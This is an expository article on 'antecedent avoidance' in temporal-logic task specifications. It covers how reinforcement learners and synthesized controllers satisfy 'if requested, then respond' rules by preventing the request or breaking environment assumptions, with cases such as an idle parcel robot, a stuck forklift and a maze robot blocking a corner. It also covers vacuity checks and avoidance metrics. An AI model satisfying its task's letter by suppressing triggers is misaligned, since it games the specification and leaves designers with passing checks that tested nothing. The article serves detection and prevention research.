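# Antecedent avoidance: how learning agents satisfy "if requested, then respond" by preventing the request

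## Request-response formulas and the agents trained on them

A warehouse robot has one rule: whenever it picks up a parcel, it must eventually deliver it. A robot that carries parcels to the loading dock all day obeys the rule, but so does a robot that stands still, because it never picks up a parcel. The second robot's behaviour is antecedent avoidance: an agent satisfies a rule of the form "if this happens, do that" by keeping the "if" part (the antecedent, in logic) from coming true. The event in the "if" part is the trigger, and the event that must follow is the response. In this example, the trigger is the pickup and the response is the delivery.

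The subject belongs mainly to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Some researchers in that field write tasks as formulas of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, and train agents to make the formulas true. Rules with the same form as the parcel rule are very common in that language. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, in fields from avionics to databases, and sorted them by form in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999). The most common form, with 245 examples, was "response", in which one event must always be followed by another. In an example from the property specification patterns project's *Survey of Property Specifications*, pressing the button on a landing guarantees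 that the lift arrives there with its doors open.

Those specifications served to check systems that engineers had already designed. Roboticists adopted the same form to tell machines what to do. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) catalogues 22 patterns drawn from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature. The parcel rule is an instance of one of them, Delayed Reaction. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) includes this pattern in the library for a translator that runs on board a robot and turns spoken-style instructions into formulas. One of the paper's rules for a mine rover is that if its sensors register gas, the rover must eventually be at the exit and report.

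### Traces, operators and the conditional

The smallest parts of such a formula are propositions, statements that are true or false at a given moment. *Pickup* is true when the robot picks up a parcel, and *deliver* is true when it sets one down at its destination. A trace records one run by listing the propositions that are true at each time step.

Linear temporal logic adds operators that range over the trace, including F ("eventually", also written ◇) and G ("always", also written □). *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) defines them for runs that end at a fixed last step H. F *deliver* holds at step *i* if *deliver* is true at some step from *i* to H. G of a statement holds at step *i* if the statement is true at every step from *i* to H. Both ranges include step *i*, so a response that occurs at the same step as its trigger is in time. Many authors use infinite traces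 instead, in which case "eventually" has no deadline.

The parcel rule becomes

G(pickup → F deliver)

which reads: at every moment, if the robot picks up a parcel, then it delivers at that moment or later. A formula of this shape is a response formula.

The arrow is the material conditional. *Pickup → F deliver* abbreviates "not *pickup*, or F *deliver*", which is how *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines it, along with most textbooks. Its truth depends only on the truth of its two parts:

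| pickup | F deliver | pickup → F deliver |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

A conditional is false in only one of the four rows of its truth table, the one where the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. It does not imply that the "if" part ever comes true, or that anyone wants it to.

Now take three runs of four steps each, with a dash where neither proposition is true.

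| Run | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | G(pickup → F deliver) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | – | pickup | – | deliver | true |
| Unanswered | – | pickup | – | – | false |
| Never triggered | – | – | – | – | true |

In the answered run, *pickup* is true only at step 1. F *deliver* is also true there, because a delivery comes at step 3, so the conditional is true. At the other steps *pickup* is false and the conditional is true by default. In the unanswered run, step 1 has a pickup with no delivery at or after it. The conditional is false at that step, which makes the whole G formula false. In the run without a trigger, F *deliver* is false at all four steps because no parcel is ever delivered, but the conditional is true at all four because *pickup* is always false. The formula holds although the response played no part in making it true, which researchers in formal verification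 call vacuous satisfaction.

The case where the trigger never occurs, the third row of the table above, is easy to overlook. Menghi and colleagues illustrate Delayed Reaction with one trace that satisfies the pattern and one that violates it, and the trigger occurs in both. A designer who learned the pattern from those two examples would have seen only the first two rows.

The formula has two other weaknesses. It sets no deadline, so on an endless trace no finite delay violates it. It also doesn't match pickups to deliveries one for one, as Dwyer and colleagues note about response properties in general, so a robot that picks up ten parcels and then delivers only the tenth satisfies it. A designer can fix both problems by adding a time limit to the response and using a separate proposition for each parcel. But a robot that stands still never picks up a parcel, so it satisfies the formula no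 matter what response follows the arrow.

The temporal logic formula F(pickup ∧ F deliver), "eventually pick up, and from then on eventually deliver", unconditionally requires a robot to fetch a parcel and deliver it. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) uses this form for a taxi that must collect a passenger and drop them off. A robot that stands still violates the formula. But one delivery satisfies it for good, and on a day when no parcel comes in, the robot fails through no fault of its own. The response form is much better suited to a standing service, where requests may come often or not at all, and that is a large part of its appeal.

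### Policies and satisfaction probability

The usual model of how a learning agent produces runs is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. For the parcel robot, a state might record where the robot is, what it is holding and which parcels are waiting, and the actions might be to move, grip, release or wait. The next state depends only on the current state, the chosen action and chance, such as whether the gripper slips.

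A labelling function connects this model to the logic by assigning to each state the propositions that are true in it. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li et al., 2021) compares this function to a set of event detectors that fire when the corresponding events happen. The formula is therefore about detector readings. If the gripper's pressure sensor supplies the label *pickup*, a signal from that sensor counts as a pickup under the formula.

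A policy gives, for each state, the probability with which the agent takes each action. Policy and decision process together fix how likely every possible run is, and each run either satisfies the formula or does not. The satisfaction probability is the chance that a run produced by the policy makes the formula true. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, write it as

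Pr(π ⊨ φ) = E[1(τ ⊨ φ)]

where π is the policy, φ the formula, τ a run drawn from the policy, and the bracketed term is 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not.

Suppose one parcel arrives each day, and one carry in twenty leaves the parcel permanently stuck under a shelf. A policy of fetching and delivering has a satisfaction probability of 0.95, while a policy of standing still has a probability of 1. This is because satisfaction probability averages yes-or-no verdicts, and a run counts as a "yes" whether the robot responded to the trigger or the trigger never occurred.

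### From formula to reward

A reinforcement learner needs rewards, so designers must turn the formula into a reward function. An ordinary reward function depends only on the current step, but whether the agent has violated the formula also depends on earlier steps. Designers therefore add a component that tracks which requests the agent still has to respond to.

The standard device is an automaton, a small machine that changes state as it reads the labels. The parcel rule needs only two states, "nothing owed" and "delivery owed". A pickup without a delivery at the same step moves the automaton from "nothing owed" to "delivery owed", and a delivery moves it back. If runs have a last step, the automaton accepts those that end in "nothing owed". If they go on forever, it accepts those that return to "nothing owed" infinitely often. The learner then works in a combined process, where each state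 pairs a warehouse state with an automaton state, and collects reward for reaching the accepting states. Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019) designed such a reward in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* and showed that an agent that maximises it also maximises the satisfaction probability, even when the transition probabilities are not known beforehand.

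The second device rewrites the formula itself. After each step, a procedure called progression replaces the formula with whatever remains to be satisfied. Start with G(pickup → F deliver). After a step in which nothing happens, the same formula remains. After a pickup, what remains is

F deliver ∧ G(pickup → F deliver)

that is, one outstanding delivery plus the standing rule. A delivery strikes out the first part. Vaezipoor and colleagues pay the agent +1 when the remaining formula reduces to "true", −1 when it reduces to "false", and nothing in between. On an endless run the parcel rule never reduces to either, since another pickup may always come and so may a late delivery, and they acknowledge that formulas which no finite run can settle give the agent no useful signal. Bacchiani avoids the problem with the fixed last step: a delivery still outstanding at that step is a violation.

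When the robot stays motionless, the automaton never leaves its starting state, "nothing owed", and the rewritten formula is the same at the last step as at the first. In both cases, the run fully satisfies the test that determines the reward.

Newer methods change how a run is tracked more than the test it must pass. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, still describe the automaton as the standard approach, but object that it can grow too large to build for complicated formulas. They train a neural network to predict, from the run so far, whether the agent will satisfy the specification, and feed what the network has learned to the policy. The simplest reward they consider still depends only on whether the whole run satisfies the specification. Bacchiani lists other ways to use formulas: a designer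 may check the formula only after training, give small extra rewards for progress towards acceptance, or run a monitor beside the learner that blocks certain actions without changing the reward.

### Why designers use formulas

One reason to specify tasks with formulas is that hand-written rewards are brittle. Littman and colleagues give an example with two routes to a goal. On the first route, the agent always passes through one bad state, such as bumping a table, before it arrives. On the second, it usually arrives cleanly, but with probability *p* it slips into a bad state and stays there forever. The designer wants the agent to reach the goal without entering a bad state, so the second route is the right one for any *p* below 1. Suppose the designer uses a reward of 1 for the goal, a penalty for each step in a bad state, and a discount that shrinks rewards by a fifth for every step of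 delay. At *p* = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes the agent choose the second route. At *p* = 0.3, no penalty does, because an agent that slips is penalized at every later step, and so raising the penalty lowers the value of the second route more than that of the first. The formula "no bad state until the goal" expresses the task correctly at every value of *p*.

Formulas also remove ambiguities in ordinary language. For example, "Visit the kitchen and the office" doesn't specify whether the order matters. Menghi and colleagues marked 102 of 436 requirements written for real robot applications as ambiguous. Such advantages have made temporal logic the usual choice in neighbouring fields too. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) cites surveys in which linear temporal logic is the predominant logic for robot requirements, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents*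 (2026) calls temporal logic the dominant specification language for verifying agents built on large language models.

Some designers hope that temporal logic will prevent specification gaming as well as make specifications clearer. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) defines specification gaming as an agent's exploiting the literal specification in a way that departs from the designer's intent. This is a problem in current systems, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests language models for it in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, Sun and Shoukry (2022) cite this danger as their reason for stating a robot's mission as a temporal logic formula. They argue that it is hard to write a reward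 function that captures exactly what a designer means.

The hope is reasonable for the tasks they have in mind. Their worked example requires the robot to reach a goal region within a time limit and avoid every obstacle on the way, so a robot that stands still outside the goal region fails. The parcel rule has no such safeguard. It is unambiguous, and the agent satisfies it while the parcels stay on the shelf. A formula can remove doubt about what the designer wrote without bringing it any closer to what the designer wanted.

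An agent that prevents the trigger is not necessarily gaming the formula, though. In one scenario that Menghi and colleagues worked out with robotics companies, a robot in an office building must go round and ask the employees to leave if it detects a fire. If the robot also clears away oily rags and no fire ever starts, its trace has the same shape as the idle parcel robot's, with no trigger and no response, and the building's owner would be very pleased. The trace would also be the same if the robot had taped over its own smoke sensor, but the owner would object to that.

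When does preventing the trigger game the specification rather than do what the designer wanted? Neither the formula nor the trace distinguishes the two cases, so what must we know about the designer's intent to tell them apart?

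## Vacuous satisfaction in formal verification

Runs that never trigger the requirement also occur in systems that involve no learning. Hardware engineers encountered them in the 1990s while using model checking to prove that circuit designs met their specifications. A model checker is a program that takes a description of a design's reachable states and the steps between them, and determines whether every possible run satisfies a formula. If a run violates the formula, the program prints that run as a counterexample for the engineer to study. If every run satisfies it, the program often prints only the word "pass".

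A passing verification result can be misleading. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example of a circuit that must acknowledge every request from its environment. If the engineer's model of the environment never sends a request, the property holds for any circuit in that environment, including a broken one that never acknowledges anything.

In *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology*, Beatty and Bryant (1994) verified an existing 16-bit microprocessor from its layout. Gurfinkel and Chechik credit them with the term "antecedent failure", the first name for the problem of a conditional passing because its "if" part never comes true.

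Three years later, Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, reported that in their experience typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design (quoted in Gurfinkel and Chechik). They added that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment, meaning the model of whatever surrounds the circuit and supplies its inputs. The 20% is one laboratory's rule of thumb about first runs, and the share in finished designs is presumably much lower, because engineers fix the problems they find in those runs. Still, the problem was common enough for toolmakers to address it, and most industrial model-checking tools include vacuity detection, according to *Timed Vacuity*.

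### A part of the formula that does not matter

A tool needs an exact definition of vacuity to detect it automatically. *Vacuity in Testing* (Ball and Kupferman, 2008) gives the definition that Beer and colleagues introduced. Suppose that a model M satisfies a formula φ, and let ψ be a subformula of φ, meaning any part of φ that is itself a formula.

- ψ *does not affect* φ in M if M still satisfies φ whatever formula one puts in place of ψ.
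- M satisfies φ *vacuously* if φ has at least one subformula that does not affect it in M.

The parcel rule, G(pickup → F deliver), is true in a warehouse where the robot never picks anything up. It stays true if we replace *deliver* with "the lights are on" or "the robot is upside down". Because *deliver* does not affect whether the rule is true there, the warehouse satisfies the rule vacuously. In a warehouse where the robot picks up parcels and delivers them all, the same replacements would make the rule false. Vacuity therefore depends on both the formula and the model, so we cannot detect it from the formula alone.

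Taken literally, the definition requires checking infinitely many replacements. Kupferman and Vardi showed that when a subformula occurs only once, it is enough to check the replacement that is hardest to satisfy, because if the formula holds under that one, it holds under all the others.

With the arrow written out, the parcel rule is G(¬pickup ∨ F deliver), where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". Because *deliver* is not negated, extra deliveries could only make "eventually a delivery", and therefore the whole bracket, true at more moments. They could not turn the G formula from true to false. Conversely, a replacement for *deliver* that is true at fewer moments makes the formula harder to satisfy, so the hardest replacement is the constant "false", which is true at no moment. If the model satisfies the formula with "false" in place of *deliver*, it satisfies the formula with any replacement.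 If it doesn't, *deliver* matters, because replacing it with "false" changes the verdict.

*Pickup* is under one negation, which reverses the direction, so replacing it with "true" makes the formula hardest to satisfy. In general, the hardest replacement is "false" if the subformula is under an even number of negations and "true" if the number is odd.

### Replacing the response by "false"

For the parcel rule, the replacement works out as follows:

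1. G(¬pickup ∨ F deliver)
2. G(¬pickup ∨ F false)
3. G(¬pickup ∨ false)
4. G ¬pickup

Line 2 replaces *deliver* with "false". "Eventually false" requires "false" to be true at some moment, which is impossible, so F false is equivalent to false, which gives line 3. "A or false" is true exactly when A is true, which gives line 4, where the robot never picks up a parcel. In general, replacing the response with "false" turns G(trigger → F response) into G ¬trigger. Ball and Kupferman give the same result for requests and acknowledgments.

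The strengthening test replaces the response with "false" and checks whether the formula still holds. If it does, the trigger never occurred and the response did not affect the result. Line 4 has the same result for any response.

A third check completes the picture. Gurfinkel and Chechik, in *How Vacuous Is Vacuous?* (2004), describe Kupferman and Vardi's procedure as three ordinary model-checking problems: the formula with "false" in place of the subformula, the formula as written, and the formula with "true" in that place, which is the easiest version to satisfy. Applied to *deliver* in the three short runs from the previous section, the checks come out like this:

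| Run | With "false" | As written | With "true" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | false | true | true | true, and the response matters |
| Unanswered | false | false | true | false, and the response matters |
| Never triggered | true | true | true | vacuously true |

A fourth verdict, "vacuously false", applies to formulas that fail even with the easiest replacement. The parcel rule can't get this verdict, because it holds on every run when "true" replaces *deliver*.

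These verdicts concern single runs, while a model checker gives one verdict on all the runs of a design together. A whole design passes the strengthening test only if the trigger occurs in none of its runs. Ball and Kupferman separate the two levels for engineers who test a system on a limited set of inputs instead of proving it correct. Under strong vacuity, the subformula makes no difference in any run the system could produce. Under weak vacuity, it made no difference in the runs the engineers tested, so either the system is strongly vacuous or the engineers need more tests. A week of warehouse logs without a pickup establishes only weak vacuity, because the robot may never pick anything up or it may have been a slow week.

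Neither check requires much computation by the standards of the field. Detecting vacuity in a whole model is in the same complexity class as model checking itself, and Ball and Kupferman prove that the one-replacement method takes polynomial time for a given set of test runs. The run-by-run version also suits learned policies, which researchers usually evaluate by sampling runs.

### Interesting witnesses

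When the strengthening test fails, the counterexample is a run that satisfies the original formula non-vacuously. Suppose a warehouse model satisfies the parcel rule, and the engineer then has the model checker verify the stronger formula G ¬pickup. If the robot sometimes picks up a parcel, this formula is false, and the checker prints a run that contains a pickup. Because every run of the model satisfies the parcel rule, this run must also contain a delivery.

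Beer and colleagues introduced the term "interesting witness" for a run that satisfies the formula non-vacuously. An engineer can inspect this run after the formula passes. The method is still in use. *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to help write security properties for chips, restates the theorem that links counterexamples to witnesses. Its example of a vacuous property is G(p → Fq), which has the same form as the parcel rule. Gurfinkel and Chechik recommend a vacuity check with every model-checking run, and consider it essential when the checker returns neither a witness nor a counterexample.

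An interesting witness proves that the design can receive a request and answer it, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. A robot that picks up and delivers one parcel on its first morning and then stands still for ten years also provides such a witness.

### What a vacuous pass shows

Beer and colleagues had found that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem, but their check replaced only one subformula in each formula, chosen in advance by fixed rules. Kupferman and Vardi's method allowed any subformula to be replaced, so it could report many more vacuous passes, and it was unclear whether engineers would want those extra reports.

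Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002), argued that they would. In one of their cases, a circuit that multiplies floating-point numbers, most properties had the form "if *p* holds now, then *q* holds three clock cycles later". Replacing *q* with "false" turned each of these into "*p* never holds". This was untrue because *p* held in the first cycle of some run, so the selective check reported nothing wrong. Purandare and Somenzi then replaced every smallest part of the formulas in turn. For one formula, which stated that valid inputs at the start give a valid output, 20 of the 24 replacements produced vacuous passes.

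Those 20 had three causes: the model of the environment never assigned a value to the input that starts the multiplier, an overflow could corrupt the top bit of the exponent, and the output was valid whatever the inputs were. The strengthening test missed all three because a single occurrence of the trigger is enough to make it fail.

The third discovery was the reverse of a missing trigger: the "then" part was always true, so the "if" part had no effect. For the parcel rule, the corresponding replacement of *pickup* with "true" gives GF deliver, which means that at every moment a delivery is still to come. A lift that stops at every floor all day, whether or not anyone has pressed a button, satisfies its rule in this way. Its pass is vacuous by the definition because the button has no effect, but the people waiting still get their lift.

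Even the answered run in the table above is vacuous in this sense, although the robot picked up a parcel and delivered it as intended. The delivery comes at the last of the four steps, so at every step a delivery is either happening or still to come, and the rule holds even with "true" in place of *pickup*. A test for antecedent avoidance should therefore replace the response and leave the trigger unchanged.

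Purandare and Somenzi also found vacuous passes that they called noise. Their example is the dining philosophers, a standard exercise in which philosophers sit round a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. The property states that two neighbours never hold the same chopstick at the same time. Its first version listed the states a philosopher could be in, such as "holding the right one" and "holding both". The thorough check reported vacuous passes only because a shorter version, "not both hands on this chopstick", was equivalent, so the engineer learned nothing new about the table. Purandare and Somenzi thought such noise was acceptable given the bugs found elsewhere, and reported that most vacuous passes in their experiments led to better verification.

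In *Vacuity in Practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) instead propose looking only for what they call temporal antecedent failure. They point to reports that verifiers don't regard every detected vacuity as a problem, and some definitions of vacuity require slow algorithms, so an engineer may wait a long time for results of no interest. Temporal antecedent failure extends antecedent failure to conditions that unfold over time. In the languages that hardware engineers use, the "if" part can be a sequence of events, such as a request, then a grant in the next clock cycle, then a transfer, and the "then" part applies when the sequence ends. The antecedent fails if the design never completes the sequence. For a rule triggered by a single event, like the parcel rule, this means that the trigger never occurs.

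In their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property, and they report that detecting it adds negligible running time. The check would not flag the tireless lift or the philosophers, because people do press the buttons and the philosophers pick up chopsticks.

The 2015 claim of "always" is compatible with the finding that some vacuities are harmless, and it fits the IBM group's 1997 claim of "always" fairly well. Ben-David worked on both papers. The IBM group's selective check and temporal antecedent failure both concentrate on conditions that never occur, while the harmless cases above come from replacing other parts of a formula. Both claims rest on their authors' experience, though, and one can imagine exceptions. A company might run its standard rules on a chip that lacks one feature, and every rule about that feature would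 then pass without being triggered. The chip would have no fault, but the engineer would still want to know that those rules had tested nothing.

Armoni and colleagues objected to the original definition of vacuity because adding unrelated propositions to the model can change a verdict of "vacuous". This can happen with the formula "if *p* is true now, it is true at the next step". Gurfinkel and Chechik proposed a more robust definition, but showed that it agrees with the original whenever the subformula in question occurs only once. In the parcel rule, *deliver* occurs once, so the strengthening test gives the same result under either definition.

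### Fixed designs and learned behaviour

A missing trigger is a reliable sign of error because, as Ball and Kupferman put it, strong vacuity suggests that some behaviour the specification's author expected cannot happen. This reasoning applies even to events that nobody wants. Suppose an engineer is verifying a fire alarm controller against the rule "if there is smoke, the alarm eventually sounds", and the model contains no smoke. The controller passes, but the engineer learns nothing about what it does when there is smoke, and so will add smoke to the model. Although the absence of smoke is good news in a real building, a verifier needs the trigger to be possible in the model whether or not anyone wants it to happen in the world.

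The verifier also examines a design that changes only when somebody edits it. In Ball and Kupferman's model of a circuit, the environment moves first and the circuit has a next state for every possible input, so it cannot block a request. If requests are missing from such a model, a person probably left them out, as somebody did with the multiplier's start signal.

A reinforcement learner may start training in a warehouse model that has no missing inputs. Parcels are on the shelves, the gripper works, the sensor registers every pickup, and pickups occur in the first days of training, while the robot is still trying actions more or less at random. Pickups can then disappear because training selects for satisfying the formula, and policies with fewer pickups satisfy it more often.

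With the trained robot, the strengthening test still detects that no trigger occurred. Hardware engineers could usually infer a mistake from a missing trigger, but that inference is no longer valid. Interpreting the result requires knowing why the trigger didn't occur and whether the robot helped prevent it.

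## Control over the trigger

Hardware engineers could treat a missing trigger as a sign of error because their circuits could not control the requests they received. Reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a temporal logic formula, also assumes that the system does not control its inputs. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, trace the problem to the logician Alonzo Church and treat it as a game between a system and its environment. At every step the environment chooses the inputs, and then the system chooses the outputs. The formula is realizable if the system has a strategy that makes it true whatever the environment does.

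Suppose a parcel desk has the formula G(request → F grant), where customers control the requests and the controller controls the grants. The controller must satisfy the formula for every sequence of requests, including one at every step, so a controller that does nothing fails once somebody asks for a parcel. The stronger formula from the strengthening test, G ¬request, is unrealizable because a customer can make it false with one request.

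This protection depends on the trigger being an input. In the parcel rule, the trigger is a pickup, which is an output because it is the robot's own action. A synthesis tool could therefore correctly return a controller that never picks anything up. If the trigger were instead "a parcel is waiting" and the environment controlled it, standing still would violate the rule.

A labelled decision process, such as the one in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), does not separate inputs from outputs. A waiting parcel, a closed gripper and a customer's finger on a button are all features of the state. If the robot can park across the conveyor belt, it can keep parcels from ever waiting, and the formula does not specify that this trigger should be left to the environment.

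### Winning by breaking the assumptions

Synthesis has its own version of the problem, one level up. Many sensible formulas are unrealizable against an environment that may do anything. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give an example from hardware design: every request must eventually get a grant, but after a "cancel" signal the controller may not grant at the next step. An environment that sends "cancel" forever makes the task impossible. Designers therefore add assumptions about the environment, and the specification becomes

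assumptions → guarantees

The specification is again a material conditional from assumptions to guarantees, so a controller can satisfy it by making the assumptions false, without meeting the guarantees. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare such a controller to a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured, and then injures a player in the last few minutes.

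One of their examples has a response formula as its guarantee:

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → F g)

Here *r* is a request and *g* is a grant. GF r means that requests keep coming forever. X means "at the next step", and ¬r W g means that no request comes until there is a grant, and none ever comes if there is no grant. Under the assumption that the environment sends infinitely many requests and never repeats one before it gets a grant, the system must answer every request.

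Now let the controller never grant anything. The environment has three options:

1. It never sends a request, which breaks its first promise.
2. It sends one request and waits for the grant. It waits forever, which also breaks the first promise.
3. It sends a second request without having had a grant, which breaks the second promise.

The assumptions are false in every case, so the specification is always true, even though under options 2 and 3 somebody asked and never got an answer.

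The controller can do this because "eventually" sets no deadline. Most work on this problem concerns GR(1), short for General Reactivity of rank 1, a restricted class of specifications whose core has the form "if these things happen infinitely often, then those things do too". Synthesis from full linear temporal logic takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, while for GR(1) the effort grows with the square of the number of states. GR(1) tools also interpret the conditional more strictly, requiring the system to obey its step-by-step rules for as long as the environment obeys its own. If the guarantee above demanded a grant at the next step, a refusal would break such a rule before the environment had broken any, and the controller would lose. But no finite run violates "eventually a grant", and Bloem and colleagues find that the refusing controller therefore still wins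 under the strict interpretation.

Synthesis tools produce such controllers. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) built a forklift whose main task was to keep delivering cargo. An early specification assumed that the station sensor's reading doesn't change while the forklift is stopped, and that a forklift driving forward eventually leaves the station. On the real robot, the controller sometimes stopped the forklift and never moved it again. The forklift had driven forward on a station, which required the environment to bring it off the station eventually, and had then stopped, which made that impossible. The second assumption is itself a response formula, with driving forward as the trigger and leaving the station as the response. The forklift activated the trigger and then blocked the response, the reverse of what the idle parcel robot does. It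 was still released from its deliveries, because the environment could no longer satisfy the assumption.

Maoz and Ringert found the cause because their tool recorded the reason for each transition and the controller had only 80 states. The final versions had 3,412 and 2,888 states, too many to inspect by hand.

*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem a decade later in a simulated delivery robot. The designer wanted to express that repeated attempts to move eventually succeed. The specification used a flag that stays on while a move is outstanding, and an assumption that, infinitely often, either the flag is off or a move completes. In one synthesized strategy, the robot enters a three-state cycle in which it repeatedly tries to put an item down and never tries to move again. Since no move can complete unless the robot attempts one, the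 flag stays on forever, the assumption fails, and the robot formally satisfies the specification without finishing its delivery.

### Remedies in synthesis

Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli called an environment "well-separated" if the system cannot force it to violate its assumptions. Maoz and Ringert later developed a check for this, which Conner and colleagues build into their own software. The check replaces all the system's obligations with a single impossible one, "infinitely often false". The system can then win only by making the environment's assumptions fail, so if it can win from any state that the environment allows it to reach, the specification is not well-separated. This check is a version of the strengthening test that replaces the entire guarantee side with "false" and searches over all strategies instead of evaluating one run.

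*Spectra* (2019) reports that the problem is common in specifications. It describes a specification language whose tools can also display the strategy that forces the violation and identify a smallest set of assumptions responsible. An engineer can then rewrite those assumptions, as Maoz and Ringert did for the forklift. Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, doubt that this works in general. In their example, a robot needs a door that is always eventually open, but the specification also says that the door never opens while the robot stands just inside it. The robot keeps the door closed by standing there forever. One exception to the assumptions would fix this, but such loopholes can be numerous and hard to find, and finding them one by one defeats the purpose of automatic synthesis.

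A stricter approach is to admit an assumption only if the environment can satisfy it whatever the agent does. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018) include this requirement in their definition of an assumption in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*. Their example of a formula that fails is "the agent eventually performs a certain action", since the agent may decide not to. A designer therefore can't repair the parcel rule by assuming that pickups will occur, because the environment can't guarantee them. Bloem and colleagues consider this kind of requirement rather strong, and it does exclude reasonable assumptions about other agents, since those agents can usually be obstructed.

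In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) keep such assumptions and restrict the controller instead. In their example, two robots share a maze three cells wide and two high, where walls force all traffic between the rows through the middle column. The controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, and it may assume that the other robot keeps visiting the remaining two. A standard tool, slugs, produced a controller that waits for the other robot to leave the lower left corner, then moves in and stays there permanently. The other robot can then never return to that corner, so the assumption fails and the controlled robot no longer has to visit its own corners.

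Majumdar and colleagues require strategies to be non-conflicting: after any finite play, the environment must still have some way to fulfil its recurring assumptions. With this requirement, their algorithm produces a robot that waits for the other to pass and then takes its own turn. Its worst-case running time grows at the same rate as in ordinary GR(1) synthesis. Ehlers and colleagues had earlier produced similarly cooperative controllers, also without leaving the complexity class of the standard problem. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) synthesize controllers that don't prevent any assumption from holding, even where they could.

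Majumdar and colleagues also prove that no formula about single runs can express non-conflictingness. The same run, in which the other robot never reaches its corner, can come from a controller that always left the way open or from one that had blocked it. Telling the two controllers apart requires knowing what else could have happened.

That carries over to learned agents, but the remedy only partly does. Non-conflictingness requires only that the event remain possible, so a robot that clears the passage for one step in every million satisfies it, because a neighbour that keeps waiting could still get through infinitely often. A learning agent's runs have probabilities, so it is more useful to measure how much rarer the event has become.

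### Rarer than under which policy?

Write Pr_π(F trigger) for the chance that the trigger occurs at least once in a run of policy π. Antecedent avoidance relative to a reference policy π₀ is then the difference

A = Pr_π₀(F trigger) − Pr_π(F trigger)

with the same environment, starting conditions and labels for both policies. If A is positive, the agent makes the trigger rarer than the reference does. On very long runs almost any policy sets off the trigger at least once, so one should fix a period, such as a day, or compare the expected number of triggers.

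The result depends heavily on π₀. Three obvious candidates are doing nothing, acting at random, and doing what a competent human would do at the robot's controls. Suppose that one parcel arrives each day. The chance of a pickup that day is 0 if the robot does nothing, 0.10 if it acts at random and 0.98 with a human at the controls. Suppose also that customers can press a button to ask for a late parcel. The corresponding chances of a press are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, since a competent operator has usually delivered the parcel before anyone asks. These invented figures give the following values of A:

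| Trigger | Robot's behaviour | Trigger probability | A against doing nothing | A against random action | A against a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup | Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Pickup | Fetches only light parcels | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.50 | 0.38 |
| Button press | Delivers promptly | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| Button press | Parks in front of the button | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |

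A robot that stands still shows no avoidance when the baseline is doing nothing, because its behavior is identical to the baseline. Inaction is therefore a useless baseline for any trigger that the agent has to bring about itself. It suits triggers that come from outside, where it shows what the agent's presence changed. Even then, "doing nothing" needs a definition, which is easy to give for a robot on a warehouse floor and much harder for a drone in flight.

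Many learners act more or less at random early in training, so a comparison with random action shows roughly how training affected the trigger. But the figure depends on the list of available actions. If the list includes a few more ways of waiting, a robot that chooses at random picks up fewer parcels.

Of the three references, only the human one detects the robot that fetches only light parcels. It also relies on a lot of unstated knowledge about the job, because a human operator fetches parcels knowing that the warehouse wants them delivered. An operator who knew only the parcel rule might do nothing.

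The last two rows are identical, although one robot made the button unnecessary and the other made it unreachable. No choice of reference separates them, because A depends only on how often the trigger occurs. A does not determine whether the designer wanted a given prevention or whether the agent deserves blame for it.

Bacchiani instead uses other trained policies as the reference. Their satisfaction probability must be within 0.02 of the audited policy's, and their ordinary task reward must differ from its reward by no more than 5% of the full range. Bacchiani then compares how vacuously the policies satisfy the formula. This shows whether one training method produces more vacuity than another at similar performance. It would miss avoidance shared by all the policies, as in a warehouse where every training method produced a robot that stands still.

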